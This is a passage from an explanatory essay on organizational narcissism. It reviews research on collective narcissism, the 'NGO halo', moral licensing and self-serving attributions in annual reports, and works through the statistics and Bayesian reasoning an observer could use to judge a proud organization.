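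A single survey can't show whether the attitude comes before the behaviour, so Cichocka and colleagues also surveyed Polish employees three times, six months apart. For each extra point of collective narcissism in one survey, people's score for using coworkers was 0.34 points higher in the next, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 0.61. Using coworkers did not clearly predict later narcissism (the estimate was 0.06, with a range from just below zero to 0.13). This is the best evidence that the attitude comes first, though something the surveys didn't measure, such as a ruthless boss, could have caused both.

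Many people also dropped out. The first survey had 557 participants, the second 239 and the third 158, which was 15 fewer than the researchers had aimed for. Results were similar when the researchers analyzed only the people who completed all three surveys. That is reassuring, but it can't show how the people who left would have answered.

Cichocka and colleagues also studied an organization with a moral purpose, the Icelandic political party Left-Green Movement. They contacted 364 active members, and 214 replied. Members who scored higher on narcissism about the party were more likely to treat fellow members as a means to an end, partly because they were more likely to see politics as a way to reach personal goals. Their scores were not clearly linked to wanting to serve the common good. So the people who feel most strongly that the world misjudges a virtuous organization may not be the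 ones most devoted to its purpose.

*Superficial in-group love?* reports the related finding that collective narcissism predicts both defending the group's image and being less loyal to the group. As Cichocka and colleagues describe that research, people who were narcissistic about their country were more willing to leave it for personal gain. A company's loudest defenders may likewise be less likely to stay through a bad year than it expects.

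In the experiment on workplace teams, Cichocka and colleagues asked the 579 British employees about their own teams, then randomly assigned each of them to describe a colleague from either that team or another one. The link between narcissism about the team and using colleagues was stronger for teammates (β = 0.29) than for outsiders, where it was weak and uncertain (β = 0.11). The researchers had preregistered the opposite prediction. They later suggested that teammates are easier to exploit because they are more useful and more trusting. This explanation is plausible, but it needs a new test because they proposed it after seeing the result. The experiment also varied only which colleague people described, not how narcissistic the teams were, so the link between narcissism and using colleagues is still a correlation.

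In all these studies, the statements about using colleagues had low reliability. Their alpha ranged from 0.46 to 0.64, below the usual standard, and did not improve when Cichocka and colleagues used a ten-statement version with the Icelandic party. Randomness in the answers usually makes a simple correlation look weaker than it is. In the first Polish study, the standard correction for this would raise the correlation from 0.19 to about 0.26.

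The more serious worry is that the statements may not all measure the same thing. In one, the speaker says the relationship matters because it helps him accomplish his goals. A surgeon could say that about an excellent anaesthetist without exploiting anyone. The participants also rated themselves, and nobody watched them at work or asked their colleagues, so some may only have been franker than others.

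### Separating narcissism from belonging

Collective narcissism and organizational identification overlap, since people seldom make great claims for a group they dislike. In the first Polish study, they correlated at 0.52. They are linked in opposite directions to treating coworkers as a means to an end, so each partly hides the other's link. An observer needs both scores to estimate either link accurately.

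The calculation is short. A standardized weight shows how much more people use their coworkers, in standard deviations, when one attitude is a standard deviation higher and the other stays the same. To get the weight for narcissism, one takes its correlation with using coworkers, subtracts the part that comes through identification, and divides by one minus the square of the correlation between the two attitudes:

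Narcissism: (0.19 − (−0.16 × 0.52)) ÷ (1 − 0.52²) = 0.273 ÷ 0.730 = 0.37

Identification: (−0.16 − (0.19 × 0.52)) ÷ (1 − 0.52²) = −0.259 ÷ 0.730 = −0.35

Cichocka and colleagues reported 0.36 and −0.34. Rounding in the correlations is enough to explain the difference.

The two weights also explain why the plain correlation was only 0.19. Someone whose narcissism is one standard deviation above average is usually about half a standard deviation above average on identification too. The higher narcissism goes with 0.37 standard deviations more use of coworkers, and the higher identification goes with about 0.18 less, which leaves 0.19. Measuring narcissism alone would have shown only about half of its link with using coworkers.

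The same formula gives these results for the other surveys:

| Survey | Narcissism and using colleagues | Identification and using colleagues | Narcissism and identification | Weight of narcissism | Weight of identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish employees, single survey | 0.19 | −0.16 | 0.52 | 0.37 | −0.35 |
| Polish employees, first of three | 0.12 | −0.11 | 0.59 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Polish employees, second of three | 0.06 | −0.17 | 0.64 | 0.29 | −0.35 |
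| Polish employees, third of three | 0.10 | −0.19 | 0.57 | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| Icelandic party members | 0.22 | −0.12 | 0.31 | 0.28 | −0.21 |
| British teams | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.07 |

In the second of the three linked surveys, a researcher who measured only narcissism would have found a correlation of 0.06 and wrongly concluded that narcissism didn't matter. Measuring only identification in the British teams would also have shown no relationship, but there the conclusion that identification didn't matter would have been roughly right.

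A sceptic may object that the weights describe a quantity that doesn't exist, because real people have both attitudes together and nobody has "narcissism with identification removed". The calculation describes a hypothetical employee who thinks his company deserves special treatment but is no gladder than average to work there. The objection has some merit. If scores follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.52, only about one employee in 300 is at least one standard deviation above average on narcissism and at least one below average on identification. A sample of 181 would probably contain one such person or none.

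Milder versions of this person are common, though. On the same assumptions, about one employee in six is above average on narcissism and below average on identification. That would be about 29 people in the first Polish study, so the comparison is between real employees, even if few are extreme cases.

The sceptic can also point out that when two attitudes go together but have opposite links with some behaviour, the calculation always makes both weights larger than the plain correlations. The growth from 0.06 to 0.29 is partly a product of the formula, and the more the two attitudes overlap, the more a small error in either correlation affects the result. The plain correlations are safer evidence. In all six surveys they are positive for narcissism and negative for identification, although several are too small to distinguish from zero. A careful observer will therefore report both the correlations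 and the weights, and will be suspicious of a finding that appears only in the weights.

To judge a single company, an observer can skip the formula and plot each employee's identification and narcissism scores on a chart. If most employees score high on identification and low on narcissism, they like the company and don't much mind what others think of it. If most score high on both, they may be proud of a company that really is underrated, or they may be vain, and the observer has to find out how good the company is to tell which. Employees who score low on identification and high on narcissism are worth interviewing, because they want the world to honour an organization they don't much enjoy belonging to.

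### How people react to criticism

A questionnaire records what people say about criticism in general, but an observer wants to know what they do when criticized. Golec de Zavala and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they asked about 200 people in Mexico for their opinions on a border wall with the United States. People who scored higher on collective narcissism were somewhat more likely to see the wall as an insult (a correlation of 0.18), and people who saw an insult were much more likely to support a boycott of American companies (0.43). After accounting for perceived insult, the researchers could not distinguish the remaining link between narcissism and the boycott from zero. This fits their theory that collective narcissists become hostile because they see disrespect where others may not. But the correlation between narcissism and perceived insult is small, and many Mexicans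 could find the wall insulting without being vain about Mexico.

An observer can adapt the idea to a company. Half the staff, chosen at random, read an invented article that criticizes the company's safety record, and the other half read one of the same length that criticizes its software. Everyone then says how fair their article was and whether the company should answer it, investigate the complaint or ignore it. If people with high communal scores tend to call the safety article unfair but accept the software one, they are probably defending the company's virtue in particular. If they tend to reject whichever article they read, they may just dislike criticism or distrust journalists. Both articles should describe plausible faults, and the observer should tell everyone afterwards that the articles were invented.

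Bad news can also affect the scores. Cichocka and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which collective narcissism rose when people felt less control over their lives or thought their group was at a disadvantage. A company that surveys its staff the week after a hostile newspaper report may therefore get higher scores than it would have a month earlier. The observer should note what was in the news and, if possible, repeat the survey in a quieter period, because a rise that fades is closer to a mood than to a lasting attitude.

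### Running the survey in a company

Employees will not answer honestly if they think their manager will see the answers. Someone who doubts that her company is more moral than its rivals may not want to say so where everyone is expected to believe it. Those who do believe it have no reason to hide their view, so fear raises the average score. An outside body should collect the answers, and it should not publish results for groups so small that a manager could guess who said what. In the two Polish projects, an agency recruited people from many organizations, which probably made it easier for them to be frank than if their own employer had sent the questionnaire.

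Repeated surveys make anonymity harder because the researcher has to match each person's answers over time. A code that only the employee knows solves most of this problem. Matching matters because critics may resign between surveys, which would raise the average score even if nobody had changed their mind. The researcher would notice this only by comparing the answers of people who took both surveys.

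A score also needs something to compare it with. In the first Polish study, the average on the five-statement form was 4.50 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the typical employee leaned towards agreeing with statements such as "My organization deserves special treatment". A company that averages 4.5 is about as narcissistic as ordinary Polish workplaces. British employees averaged 4.32 for their teams, and the Icelandic party members averaged 3.92 on the nine-statement form. These are particular samples from three countries, so rival companies in the same industry would make a better comparison. The observer should use the same number of answer points as the comparison study, because an average of 4.0 is above the middle of a six-point scale but in the middle of a seven-point one.

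Asking employees the same questions about another group, such as their country, helps explain a high score. People who hold the narcissistic belief about one of their groups tend to hold it about others, according to *Collective narcissism and White supremacy*. If employees score as high for their country as for their employer, the company may only have hired people who feel that way about all their groups. If they score high only for their employer, the cause is more likely something about the company.

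How many people to survey depends on what the observer wants to find out. In the Polish studies, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2. With a random sample of 30 employees, the company's true average could easily be 0.4 points above or below the sample average. With 100 employees, the margin shrinks to a little over 0.2. To have a good chance of detecting a half-point difference between two companies, the observer needs about 90 people from each. Finding a link between narcissism and some behaviour takes a larger sample. Cichocka and colleagues aimed for at least 173 people to detect a correlation of 0.21. A firm with forty employees can survey all of them, which removes sampling error, but people who refuse to answer are still a problem.

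The hardest decision is whether to treat the average of individual answers as the company's score. Two companies can both average 4.5 when nearly everyone in one scores between 4 and 5, while half the people in the other score 2.5 and half score 6.5. The average describes the first company fairly well but nobody in the second, where the observer should report two groups and find out who belongs to each. If the high scorers are the sales staff, their scores describe the sales department rather than the whole company.

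Even when colleagues broadly agree, an average is worth using only if companies differ from one another. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in scores lies between companies and the rest lies between colleagues in the same company (an intraclass correlation of 0.1). An average of five employees would then be a very unreliable measure of their company, with a reliability of 0.36 on the same scale as alpha, while an average of fifty would reach 0.85. The observer has to survey several companies to find the real share. Someone who has surveyed only one can report what its staff believe but can't say how well the average measures anything distinctive about the company.

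Cichocka and colleagues compared individuals, so their results don't show that companies with high average scores are worse places to work. The more narcissistic employees might use their colleagues more in every company, while the companies with the highest averages also had the strictest managers and the least exploitation overall. To find out whether they are worse, a researcher would have to compare many companies, preferably using complaints or staff turnover instead of employees' accounts of their own behavior.

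Finally, an average counts the receptionist and the chief executive equally, though the chief executive has far more influence over whether the company publishes a damaging report. A separate score for senior managers would be better, but in a company with eight directors it would break the promise of anonymity, and directors who know their answers will be reported as a group have a strong reason to answer modestly. The minutes of their meetings and the decisions they signed are better evidence than a questionnaire.

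## Why a moral mission makes the fault harder to see

Duchon and Drake argue that an extremely narcissistic organization has no moral identity and is too absorbed in its own anxieties to articulate a just purpose. This theory fits poorly with organizations whose people constantly talk about morality. For example, a charity that drills wells in poor villages and paints its just purpose on its trucks can't be an extreme narcissist under the theory, however vain its staff are.

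Duchon and Drake's theory wrongly treats moral identity as all or nothing. People can keep believing their organization is honest after they have stopped acting honestly, as Arthur Andersen's staff did. Because Duchon and Drake took most of their cases from finance and energy, where people mainly admired their own cleverness, they had little reason to ask what happens when people admire their organization's goodness.

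Their article gives part of the answer, though, when it cites Ketola's study of the oil company for the claim that organizations find it more important to feel moral than to face the immorality of what they have done. This makes no sense for an organization whose self-image has nothing to do with morality. A trader who is proud of his cleverness can admit fairly easily that he was unkind to a customer, but someone who is proud of her kindness will find that much harder.

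Pride in virtue is also hard to notice from the inside. Duchon and Drake write that an organization's own reference point can overshadow the one used outside it. At a bank, the internal reference point may be the profit on a trade, and most of the staff know that a profitable trade can still be wrong. At the well charity, it is "what's best for the villagers". Staff who apply that test feel they have already asked the moral question, so they don't ask whether the villagers would agree.

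Following MacIntyre, Duchon and Drake say that members of a virtuous organization accept the authority of standards and the inadequacy of their own performance, which suggests a way to tell the difference. If the well charity's director says without prompting that a fifth of the wells run dry within three years and that this is far too many, the charity's moral identity probably influences how it acts.

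### An Indian charity that answered to itself

Ganesh (2003), in another article called *Organizational Narcissism*, studied how staff talked about technology at a non-governmental organization (NGO) that served rural people in India. The NGO was developing a for-profit information system, and its staff spoke of "appropriate technology", which usually means tools that are cheap and simple enough for the people who will use them. Ganesh argued that this way of talking favoured markets, and that the NGO came to define the villagers as a passive market. It also defined its identity by its own legitimacy instead of its accountability to the public, which is what he meant by organizational narcissism. His dissertation, *Economy over ecology*, which seems to concern the same organization, adds that the NGO justified its move into information technology by self-interest and not by justice or the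 public interest.

Analyzing how people talk can't establish whether they overrated their own virtue. Ganesh also wrote as a critic of what he called transnational capitalist ideology. Someone with other politics might think that selling villagers a service respects them more than giving it away, because customers can refuse to buy. So Ganesh's evidence is about whom the NGO answered to, much as Hatch and Schultz's evidence on Shell was about whether its managers listened.

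The people who pay for a charity's work are usually not the people who benefit from it. If a charity digs wells, the villagers know whether the wells work, but donors' money keeps the charity open. The charity can therefore keep a good reputation for years while its wells fail. An observer can ask when the people the charity serves last made it change a plan.

### The NGO halo

A more systematic line of research grew out of Isabel de Bruin Cardoso's work advising the United Nations and various NGOs on preventing sexual harassment and abuse, which she recalls in *The NGO Halo effect*. Most already had auditable rules and programmes, but these did not always prevent or detect abuse. Duchon and Drake would suspect that such programmes existed for show. De Bruin Cardoso wondered whether people in NGOs thought good organizations didn't need them.

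She calls the glorification of an NGO's mission, morals and people the "NGO halo". De Bruin Cardoso, Kaptein and Meijs, in *Exploring the dark side of NGO moral goodness*, explain it partly by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts. People can relieve this discomfort by explaining the facts away. In their framework, the halo leads to wrongdoing in three ways, all of which could happen at the well charity:

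- **Moral justification:** people put the mission above everything else, so the end justifies the means. The charity has drilled 400 wells, of which 90 are dry. The fundraisers report 400, because the true figure would reduce donations and leave some village without water.
- **Moral superiority:** people put the NGO's values above the law or social norms. The engineers skip the arsenic test that the district requires, because they think that its officials have never cared about the villagers.
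- **Moral naivety:** people assume their colleagues are good, so they don't supervise them. A much-loved manager hires his nephew, and nobody asks who else applied.

Moral naivety needn't involve organizational narcissism. Nobody at the charity has rejected evidence about the nephew, because nobody has looked for any. Their naivety becomes narcissism when someone complains and her colleagues treat the complaint as an insult to a good man.

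For *How moral goodness drives unethical behaviour in NGOs* (2024), de Bruin Cardoso, Russell and colleagues tested the framework by interviewing 34 staff and volunteers from a range of NGOs around the world. Some interviewees called their colleagues "heroes" and "angels". They described 151 cases of unethical behaviour, and the researchers related 139 of them, or 92 per cent, to the halo. Moral naivety accounted for 45 per cent of all cases, moral superiority for 25 per cent and moral justification for 22 per cent. Interviewees most often mentioned corrupt recruitment, such as favouritism, which came up in 47 per cent of the interviews. Moral justification was especially associated with false reports, usually to donors, and with cover-ups.

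The 92 per cent figure is weak evidence because the researchers started with wrongs and then judged which of them fitted the framework. It doesn't measure how often people with the same glowing view of their NGO behaved well. Favouritism in hiring is also common in organizations that nobody considers especially virtuous. De Bruin Cardoso and colleagues accept that their study can't show that the halo was the only or main cause of any of the wrongs.

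Surveys partly remedy this, because they include people who report little wrongdoing. *How the 'NGO Halo' Increases Risk of Unethical Practices* (De Bruin Cardoso, Meyer and Kaptein, 2025) presents a questionnaire for measuring the halo. In two studies with 804 participants in total, people with a stronger halo reported more unethical behaviour. *'NGO halo effect' associated with unethical behaviour in & by charities* (May, 2024) describes a survey of 256 charity employees, many of whom strongly believed that their cause was "sacred". It also reports that glorifying the mission, the morals or the people was associated with more unethical behaviour.

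A statistically significant link can still be weak. With 256 people, a correlation of about 0.12 would be significant. The causation may also run the other way. A fundraiser who has inflated the number of wells may start to think of the mission as sacred because this makes the lie easier to live with, as dissonance theory would predict. But people who think their colleagues are very moral probably overlook some of their misconduct, so surveys that rely on members to report it could understate the link.

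### Whether a good record licenses later wrongs

Someone who has done a lot of good may feel entitled to a lapse. Psychologists call this moral licensing, and Ormiston and Wong (2013) looked for it in companies. They predicted that socially responsible companies would later treat people worse, because responsible acts earn their leaders "moral credits". According to Nealon's account of the study for the University of California, they found this pattern, and it was stronger where the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

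*CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a review, applies the idea to Enron. The company's chief executive, Kenneth Lay, gave generously and became a leading figure in American philanthropy, and the review argues that he later treated this as licence to behave irresponsibly. But his reputation may simply have made people less suspicious of him, which would have made fraud easier whether or not he felt entitled to cheat.

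The order of events is hard to interpret in larger samples too. *The Conditional Effect of CEO Organizational Identification on the CSR-CSIR Interrelationship*, a conference paper, notes that companies may also take up good works after doing wrong, which psychologists call moral cleansing. In a company that alternates between good works and wrongdoing, a good year will often come before a bad one even if nobody felt that the good works entitled them to do wrong.

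The experimental evidence for moral licensing has weakened over time. Blanken and colleagues (2015), in *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that some null results were never published. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tried to correct for this in two ways. One correction left an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, and the other left no effect.

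Several attempts to repeat individual experiments have also failed. In a 2009 study, people who wrote about their own good traits then gave less to charity. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* repeated the study with groups of 105, 150 and 940 people and did not find the effect in any of them. Monin and Miller (2001) found that people who had first had a chance to show that they weren't prejudiced were more willing to express a preference that might look prejudiced. Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, notes that Many Labs 3, a large replication project, reproduced this result with a smaller effect. But when Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the experiment using a plan that reviewers had approved in advance, the reviewers' recommendation was titled "No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect".

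*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, may explain some of the disagreement. After correction for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when other people observed the participants and almost exactly zero when nobody did. If that is right, licensing depends more on reputation than on a private sense of moral credit. People would then behave worse after an audience has seen them do good, perhaps because they expect the audience to be forgiving.

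This would fit Ormiston and Wong's finding about chief executives with a public moral image. It would also mean that part of the danger comes from the donors, journalists and regulators who admire the organization. However, these experiments were on individuals, and a board of directors may behave differently. For now, moral licensing is a reason to look harder at an organization after it wins an award, but not a reason to think the award made anyone behave worse.

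### Wrongs for the organization's sake

There is firmer evidence that loyal people will do wrong to help their employer. Management scholars call this unethical pro-organizational behaviour, and it includes destroying incriminating files and exaggerating a company's achievements to the public. *Investigating When and Why Psychological Entitlement Predicts Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* gives the example of the German engineering firm Siemens, which had to pay €2.5 billion in fines because employees had paid bribes to win large contracts. An Italian manager there said the alternative to bribery was to turn down a project and lose a foothold in the market.

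The same paper reports a survey of 252 employees at a Chinese textile company. They rated their agreement with statements such as "My organization's successes are my successes", and how willing they would be to do wrong for the company, for instance by exaggerating the truth about its products to customers. This willingness had a correlation of 0.28 with identification with the company and 0.74 with psychological entitlement, the belief that one deserves good treatment whether or not one has earned it. Entitlement and willingness were more strongly related among employees who identified more with the company.

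A correlation of 0.74 between feeling entitled and being willing to lie to a customer is suspiciously high for two different attitudes. Employees who are frank enough to admit one may also be frank enough to admit the other. The survey measured willingness to lie rather than actual lies, but its results suggest that loyalty is more dangerous in people who feel entitled. About 63 per cent of the variation in willingness was between the company's 24 teams rather than within them, so an observer who interviews one department could get the wrong idea of the company.

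Loyalty may produce some of the entitlement. *The malevolent side of organizational identification* (Naseer, Bouckenooghe and colleagues, 2019) collected data at several points in time from 306 service-sector employees in Pakistan and from their peers. Employees who identified more strongly with their organization felt more entitled, and those who felt more entitled did more wrong on its behalf. The link between identification and entitlement was stronger among employees with manipulative personalities.

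Neither study was about a moral mission, but a mission could plausibly make this worse by giving people a better excuse. A fundraiser at the well charity can say, perhaps truthfully, that children would have gone thirsty, whereas the Siemens manager could say only that his company would have lost business.

### Image and deeds

People who care mainly about their organization's reputation for goodness will probably neglect goodness itself. The finding that collective narcissists defend their group's image but are less loyal to the group offers some support for this.

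But vanity can also lead to good deeds. *CEO Narcissism and CSR* studied 1,208 Indian firms over five years and found that firms with more narcissistic chief executives used more of the rhetoric of virtue and, through this, invested more in social responsibility. That spending presumably helped some people, whatever the motive.

A vain organization may therefore do plenty of good where people can see it. The well charity's director might drill more new wells than a modest director would, because donors come to the opening ceremonies, but put off repairing old pumps because repairs get little attention. An observer can check for this by comparing the budget for work that donors see with the budget for work that they don't, since an underfunded repair team is better evidence of misplaced priorities than a boastful brochure.

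### What can be said for a mission

A moral mission may well make an organization behave better. Someone who takes a pay cut to drill wells probably cares whether the wells work, and may be quicker than most employees to protest when they don't. In an experiment and a field study, Sturm, Jolly and Williams (2022), *It's a Matter of Organizational Pride*, found that employees who saw their organization as virtuous and competent took more pride in it, and that this pride affected how well they did their jobs and how much they helped beyond their duties. They did not study honesty, however, and employees who help their colleagues can also help them hide dry wells.

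A mission also gives critics something to quote. Human rights groups that objected to the Chinese mill could appeal to Liz Claiborne's pride in not exploiting poor workers, an appeal that would have been useless against a company that had made no such claim.

People who would forgive a clothing company for a misleading report may stop donating to a charity that publishes one, because it seems hypocritical. This gives the charity's directors a strong reason to be honest, but once someone has written a misleading report, the directors have an equally strong reason to hide that it was misleading.

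Not every departure from outside norms is a moral fault. De Bruin Cardoso (2025) cites Women on Waves, which offers abortion services in countries where abortion is illegal, as an organization that puts its own values above local law. Some people see this as lawbreaking and others as courage, and who is right depends on the ethics of abortion rather than on how the organization's members see themselves. The reformers who first objected to legal cruelties also thought they knew better than the law. So an observer who finds that an organization defies a norm should ask whether its members can defend that choice to people who don't already share their values.

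The good effects may also last. *Influences of past moral behavior* (Ferguson et al., 2024) pooled results from 31,242 participants and found that good behaviour reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour afterwards. In other research, people who did good sometimes kept doing so.

De Bruin Cardoso argues that "good" organizations are particularly prone to bad behaviour. Her examples include the British Post Office, which unjustly prosecuted nearly 1,000 of the people who ran its branches. But she also mentions scandals at Volkswagen, Barings Bank and KPMG, and a list of scandals can't show which kind of organization has more of them. The Post Office's faulty accounting software also explains its prosecutions at least as well as any belief in its own goodness does.

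The research on charities supports a narrower claim, that a moral mission gives people particular ways to excuse or miss wrongs. This is compatible with the case for missions, because an organization can commit fewer wrongs and still leave more of them uncorrected. Suppose an ordinary firm has ten serious lapses a year and catches seven, while a charity has six and catches two. The charity's people behave better, but four of its lapses go uncorrected, compared with three at the firm. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows why evidence that a charity's staff are unusually decent doesn't settle whether anyone should check their work.

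### From charities to firms

De Bruin Cardoso's framework traces the halo to the fact that NGOs are private, voluntary and unable to distribute profits to owners. Many companies with a mission are also private, but they pay market wages and their investors expect a return. Their staff should be less likely to assume that their colleagues are virtuous, and outsiders should be more skeptical of them. Moral naivety, the most common route in the interviews, may therefore be weaker in firms, except perhaps in young ones where people took low pay because they believed in the cause.

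Moral justification probably carries over more easily to firms, because there the same act often serves the mission and makes money. When a salesman at a solar-panel company exaggerates how much a customer will save, he earns a commission and, as he sees it, cuts emissions. He doesn't have to decide which of these was his reason. A charity worker who lies to a donor may also be protecting her job, but she seldom gets a share of the donation.

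The studies of employees who do wrong for their company cover commercial firms but don't examine moral missions, and the halo studies cover organizations that have a mission but no owners who profit. It is reasonable to apply both to a mission-driven firm, but that inference is weaker than either set of findings. A researcher could test it by giving a version of the halo questionnaire to the sales staff of several solar companies and comparing the scores with customers' complaints. Complaints would be better evidence than the staff's own reports, since a salesman who believes he is saving the planet may not remember his exaggerations as lies.

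## Weighing the signs without convicting every proud organization

Organizations of every kind boast, make excuses and ignore memos. Such a sign counts against an organization only if narcissistic organizations show it more often than others do, so an observer has to know how common it is among ordinary ones. Researchers have been counting instances of self-serving attribution, one of the defences on Brown's list, since the early 1980s.

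### What ordinary companies tell their shareholders

Researchers who study how companies explain their results usually use the letter to shareholders, in which a chairman or chief executive discusses the year's results at the front of the annual report. Bettman and Weitz (1983), in *Attributions in the Boardroom*, studied 181 letters from American companies in four industries, some from 1972, a good year for the economy, and some from 1974, a bad one. They coded each explanation separately and found that managers tended to credit good results to lasting causes that the company controlled, and to blame bad results on temporary causes that it didn't.

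Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer (1983), in *The justification of organizational performance*, compared the 1977 letters of 49 extremely successful American companies with those of 32 extremely unsuccessful ones. They found self-serving explanations too, but no significant difference between the two groups, so the habit doesn't seem to be a sign that a company is in trouble. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated Bettman and Weitz's study with 208 reports from Singapore and found the same general pattern, so the habit isn't uniquely American either.

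Tessarolo, Pagliarussi and da Luz (2010), in *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives*, studied the letters of 49 listed Brazilian companies for 2002, a bad year, and 2003, a good one. Among 1,957 phrases they found 234 that gave a cause for a result. They coded each result as good or bad and each cause as internal (such as strategy or know-how) or external (such as inflation or the weather). Managers credited the company for 162 of the 180 good results (90 per cent) and blamed something outside it for 45 of the 54 bad ones (83 per cent). Even companies that did well in the good year gave self-serving explanations 84 per cent of the time.

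If the ferry company takes credit for nine successes in ten and blames fog, fuel prices or the harbour authority for five failures in six, it is average by the Brazilian standard.

Each letter also contains few explanations to count. The Brazilian letters averaged between two and three each, and only about one explanation of bad news for every two letters. Ten years of the ferry company's letters might therefore contain five explanations of bad news. If the company is as ready to blame outsiders as the average Brazilian one, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will do so all five times (0.83 to the fifth power). About two in five ordinary companies would therefore be expected to blame outsiders every time over ten years, even though such a record would look damning in a newspaper.

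Letters also leave out some failures. *Attribution Locus and the Timeliness of Long-lived Asset Write-downs* (2025) cites evidence that companies are less likely to disclose a bad event when they expect to be blamed for it. Because the failures that managers explain in public are partly the ones they are comfortable explaining, an observer should start from an outside list, such as the regulator's record of accidents, and then look for what the company said about each.

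### Whether managers believe their own letters

A self-serving explanation can be true. Managers plan to succeed, so it is reasonable for them to credit the plan when they do, and natural to look for what got in the way when they fail. Researchers call this the informational account of self-serving explanations. In the motivational account, people give such explanations to protect their self-esteem or their image.

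Bettman and Weitz tried to separate the informational account from the motivational one by comparing good and bad years. If managers are only reasoning from what they see, they should blame the economy mainly when the economy is bad. If they are defending themselves, they should find excuses in good years as well. The results were mixed. Explanations of bad news fitted the informational account better, while explanations of good news fitted the motivational one better. Tsang's data strongly supported the informational account. In Brazil, though, companies that did badly in the good year still blamed outside causes for all nine pieces of bad news that they explained. Nine is a small number, but it is hard to see why managers who were reasoning soundly would blame outside causes every time.

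Managers may also know what went wrong and write whatever makes the best impression. Salancik and Meindl (1984) made the strongest case for this by comparing the shareholder letters of American companies with stable and unstable performance over 18 years. Managers protecting their self-esteem should make more excuses when results are erratic, but those at unstable companies accepted responsibility for both good and bad results more than those at stable companies did. When they did mention outside causes, they also announced executive changes, as if to show that someone was dealing with the problem. Salancik and Meindl concluded that these managers lacked real control over their results and wanted to appear to have it.

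*Self‐serving attributions, managerial cognition, and company performance* (Clapham and Schwenk, 1991) found that managers of public utilities took credit for good outcomes and blamed the environment for poor ones. Clapham and Schwenk chose utilities because they expected regulators to see through attempts to manage impressions, so the habit should be weaker there if it were only public relations. Since they still found it, they suggested that it comes from how managers make sense of events. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because utilities also write to their shareholders, who may be easier to please.

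Blaming outsiders can benefit companies and their executives. *The Blame Game* (Zhou, 2014) found that investors underreact to bad news when managers attribute it to external factors, and that executives are then less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. *Drilling their Own Graves*, a study of the big European oil and gas companies, argues that their defensive responses to climate change are a strategic resource and not merely bad management.

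Since all three motives produce the same letter, a self-serving annual report is very weak evidence of organizational narcissism.

### Coding the reply to an accusation

How an organization answers a specific accusation is more informative, because the observer can compare the answer with what happened. Ketola (2006), in *Corporate Psychological Defences*, did this for an oil refinery and its parent company during an oil spill. She sorted their defences using four kinds of reply that an earlier scholar, Swajkowski, had distinguished: refusals, excuses, justifications and concessions. They differ in whether the speaker accepts responsibility and whether he admits that the act did harm. For the ferry that hit the pier, the coding might look like this:

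| Reply | Accepts responsibility? | Admits harm? | What the ferry company might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | No | "There was no steering fault." |
| Excuse | No | Yes | "The collision was serious, but the fog caused it." |
| Justification | Yes | No | "We chose to sail, and the damage was trivial." |
| Concession | Yes | Yes | "We sailed with a known fault and people got hurt." |

Many replies don't fit neatly into one row. *From “We Didn’t Do It” to “We’ve Learned Our Lesson”* (Schoultz and Flyghed, 2019), a study of how three Swedish companies answered accusations of wrongdoing, describes partial admissions, in which a spokesman accepts that something happened but calls it an isolated incident. Coders need a rule for these before they start. They could code such a statement as a concession only if the speaker names what the company did wrong.

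An observer also needs to date each reply, because Ketola thinks the four kinds have different effects. In her account, refusals keep people from noticing the gap between what the company says and what it does, and excuses slow down change that comes too fast. Justifications prepare the company for change, and concessions imply that change has begun. If she is right, a company that moves from refusal to concession in three weeks is healthier than one that is still refusing after three years. She also found that defences delayed and interrupted the response to the spill. An observer can check this by comparing the dates of the statements with those of the clean-up.

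A single spill can't show that the replies usually come in this order or mean these things. A concession may be another way to manage impressions, as it probably was for Salancik and Meindl's unstable companies. In an earlier paper, *Eco‐psychological profiling*, Ketola (2004) identified 18 defences in an oil company during a spill. Only sublimation, the redirection of a painful feeling into useful work, allowed the company to take responsibility. She argued that a company's choice of defences during a crisis reveals its true personality, and described twelve personality types. Two coders who can reliably tell a refusal from an excuse may still disagree on 18 defences, let alone on a personality, so an observer should stick to the four replies.

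The coding records what the company said, whether or not it was true, so the table lists "There was no steering fault" as a refusal even if the steering was perfect.

### How much a sign should change the estimate

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising an estimate using new evidence. It is easiest to understand by counting. If 200 of 1,000 companies are narcissistic, an observer who knows only that the ferry company is one of the 1,000 should put the chance that it is narcissistic at 20 per cent.

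The observer then learns that the ferry company's directors claim it is unlike any other. Suppose that 95 per cent of narcissistic companies make such a claim and so do 85 per cent of the others. That is 190 of the 200 narcissistic companies and 680 of the 800 others, or 870 in all. The claim therefore raises the chance that the ferry company is narcissistic from 20 per cent to 190 ÷ 870, or about 22 per cent.

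Now suppose that the observer had instead found that managers ignored a documented warning about the steering, and that 60 per cent of narcissistic companies would do this, but only 15 per cent of the others. That is 120 companies of each kind, so the chance is 120 ÷ 240, or 50 per cent. In general, one multiplies the starting probability by the share of narcissistic companies that show the sign, and divides by the share of all companies that show it:

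(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 ÷ 0.24 = 0.50

The same counting shows what follows if the sign is missing:

| What the observer finds | Narcissistic companies (of 200) | Other companies (of 800) | Chance that the company is narcissistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be unique | 190 | 680 | 22% |
| Makes no such claim | 10 | 120 | 8% |
| Ignored a documented warning | 120 | 120 | 50% |
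| Acted on the warning | 80 | 680 | 11% |

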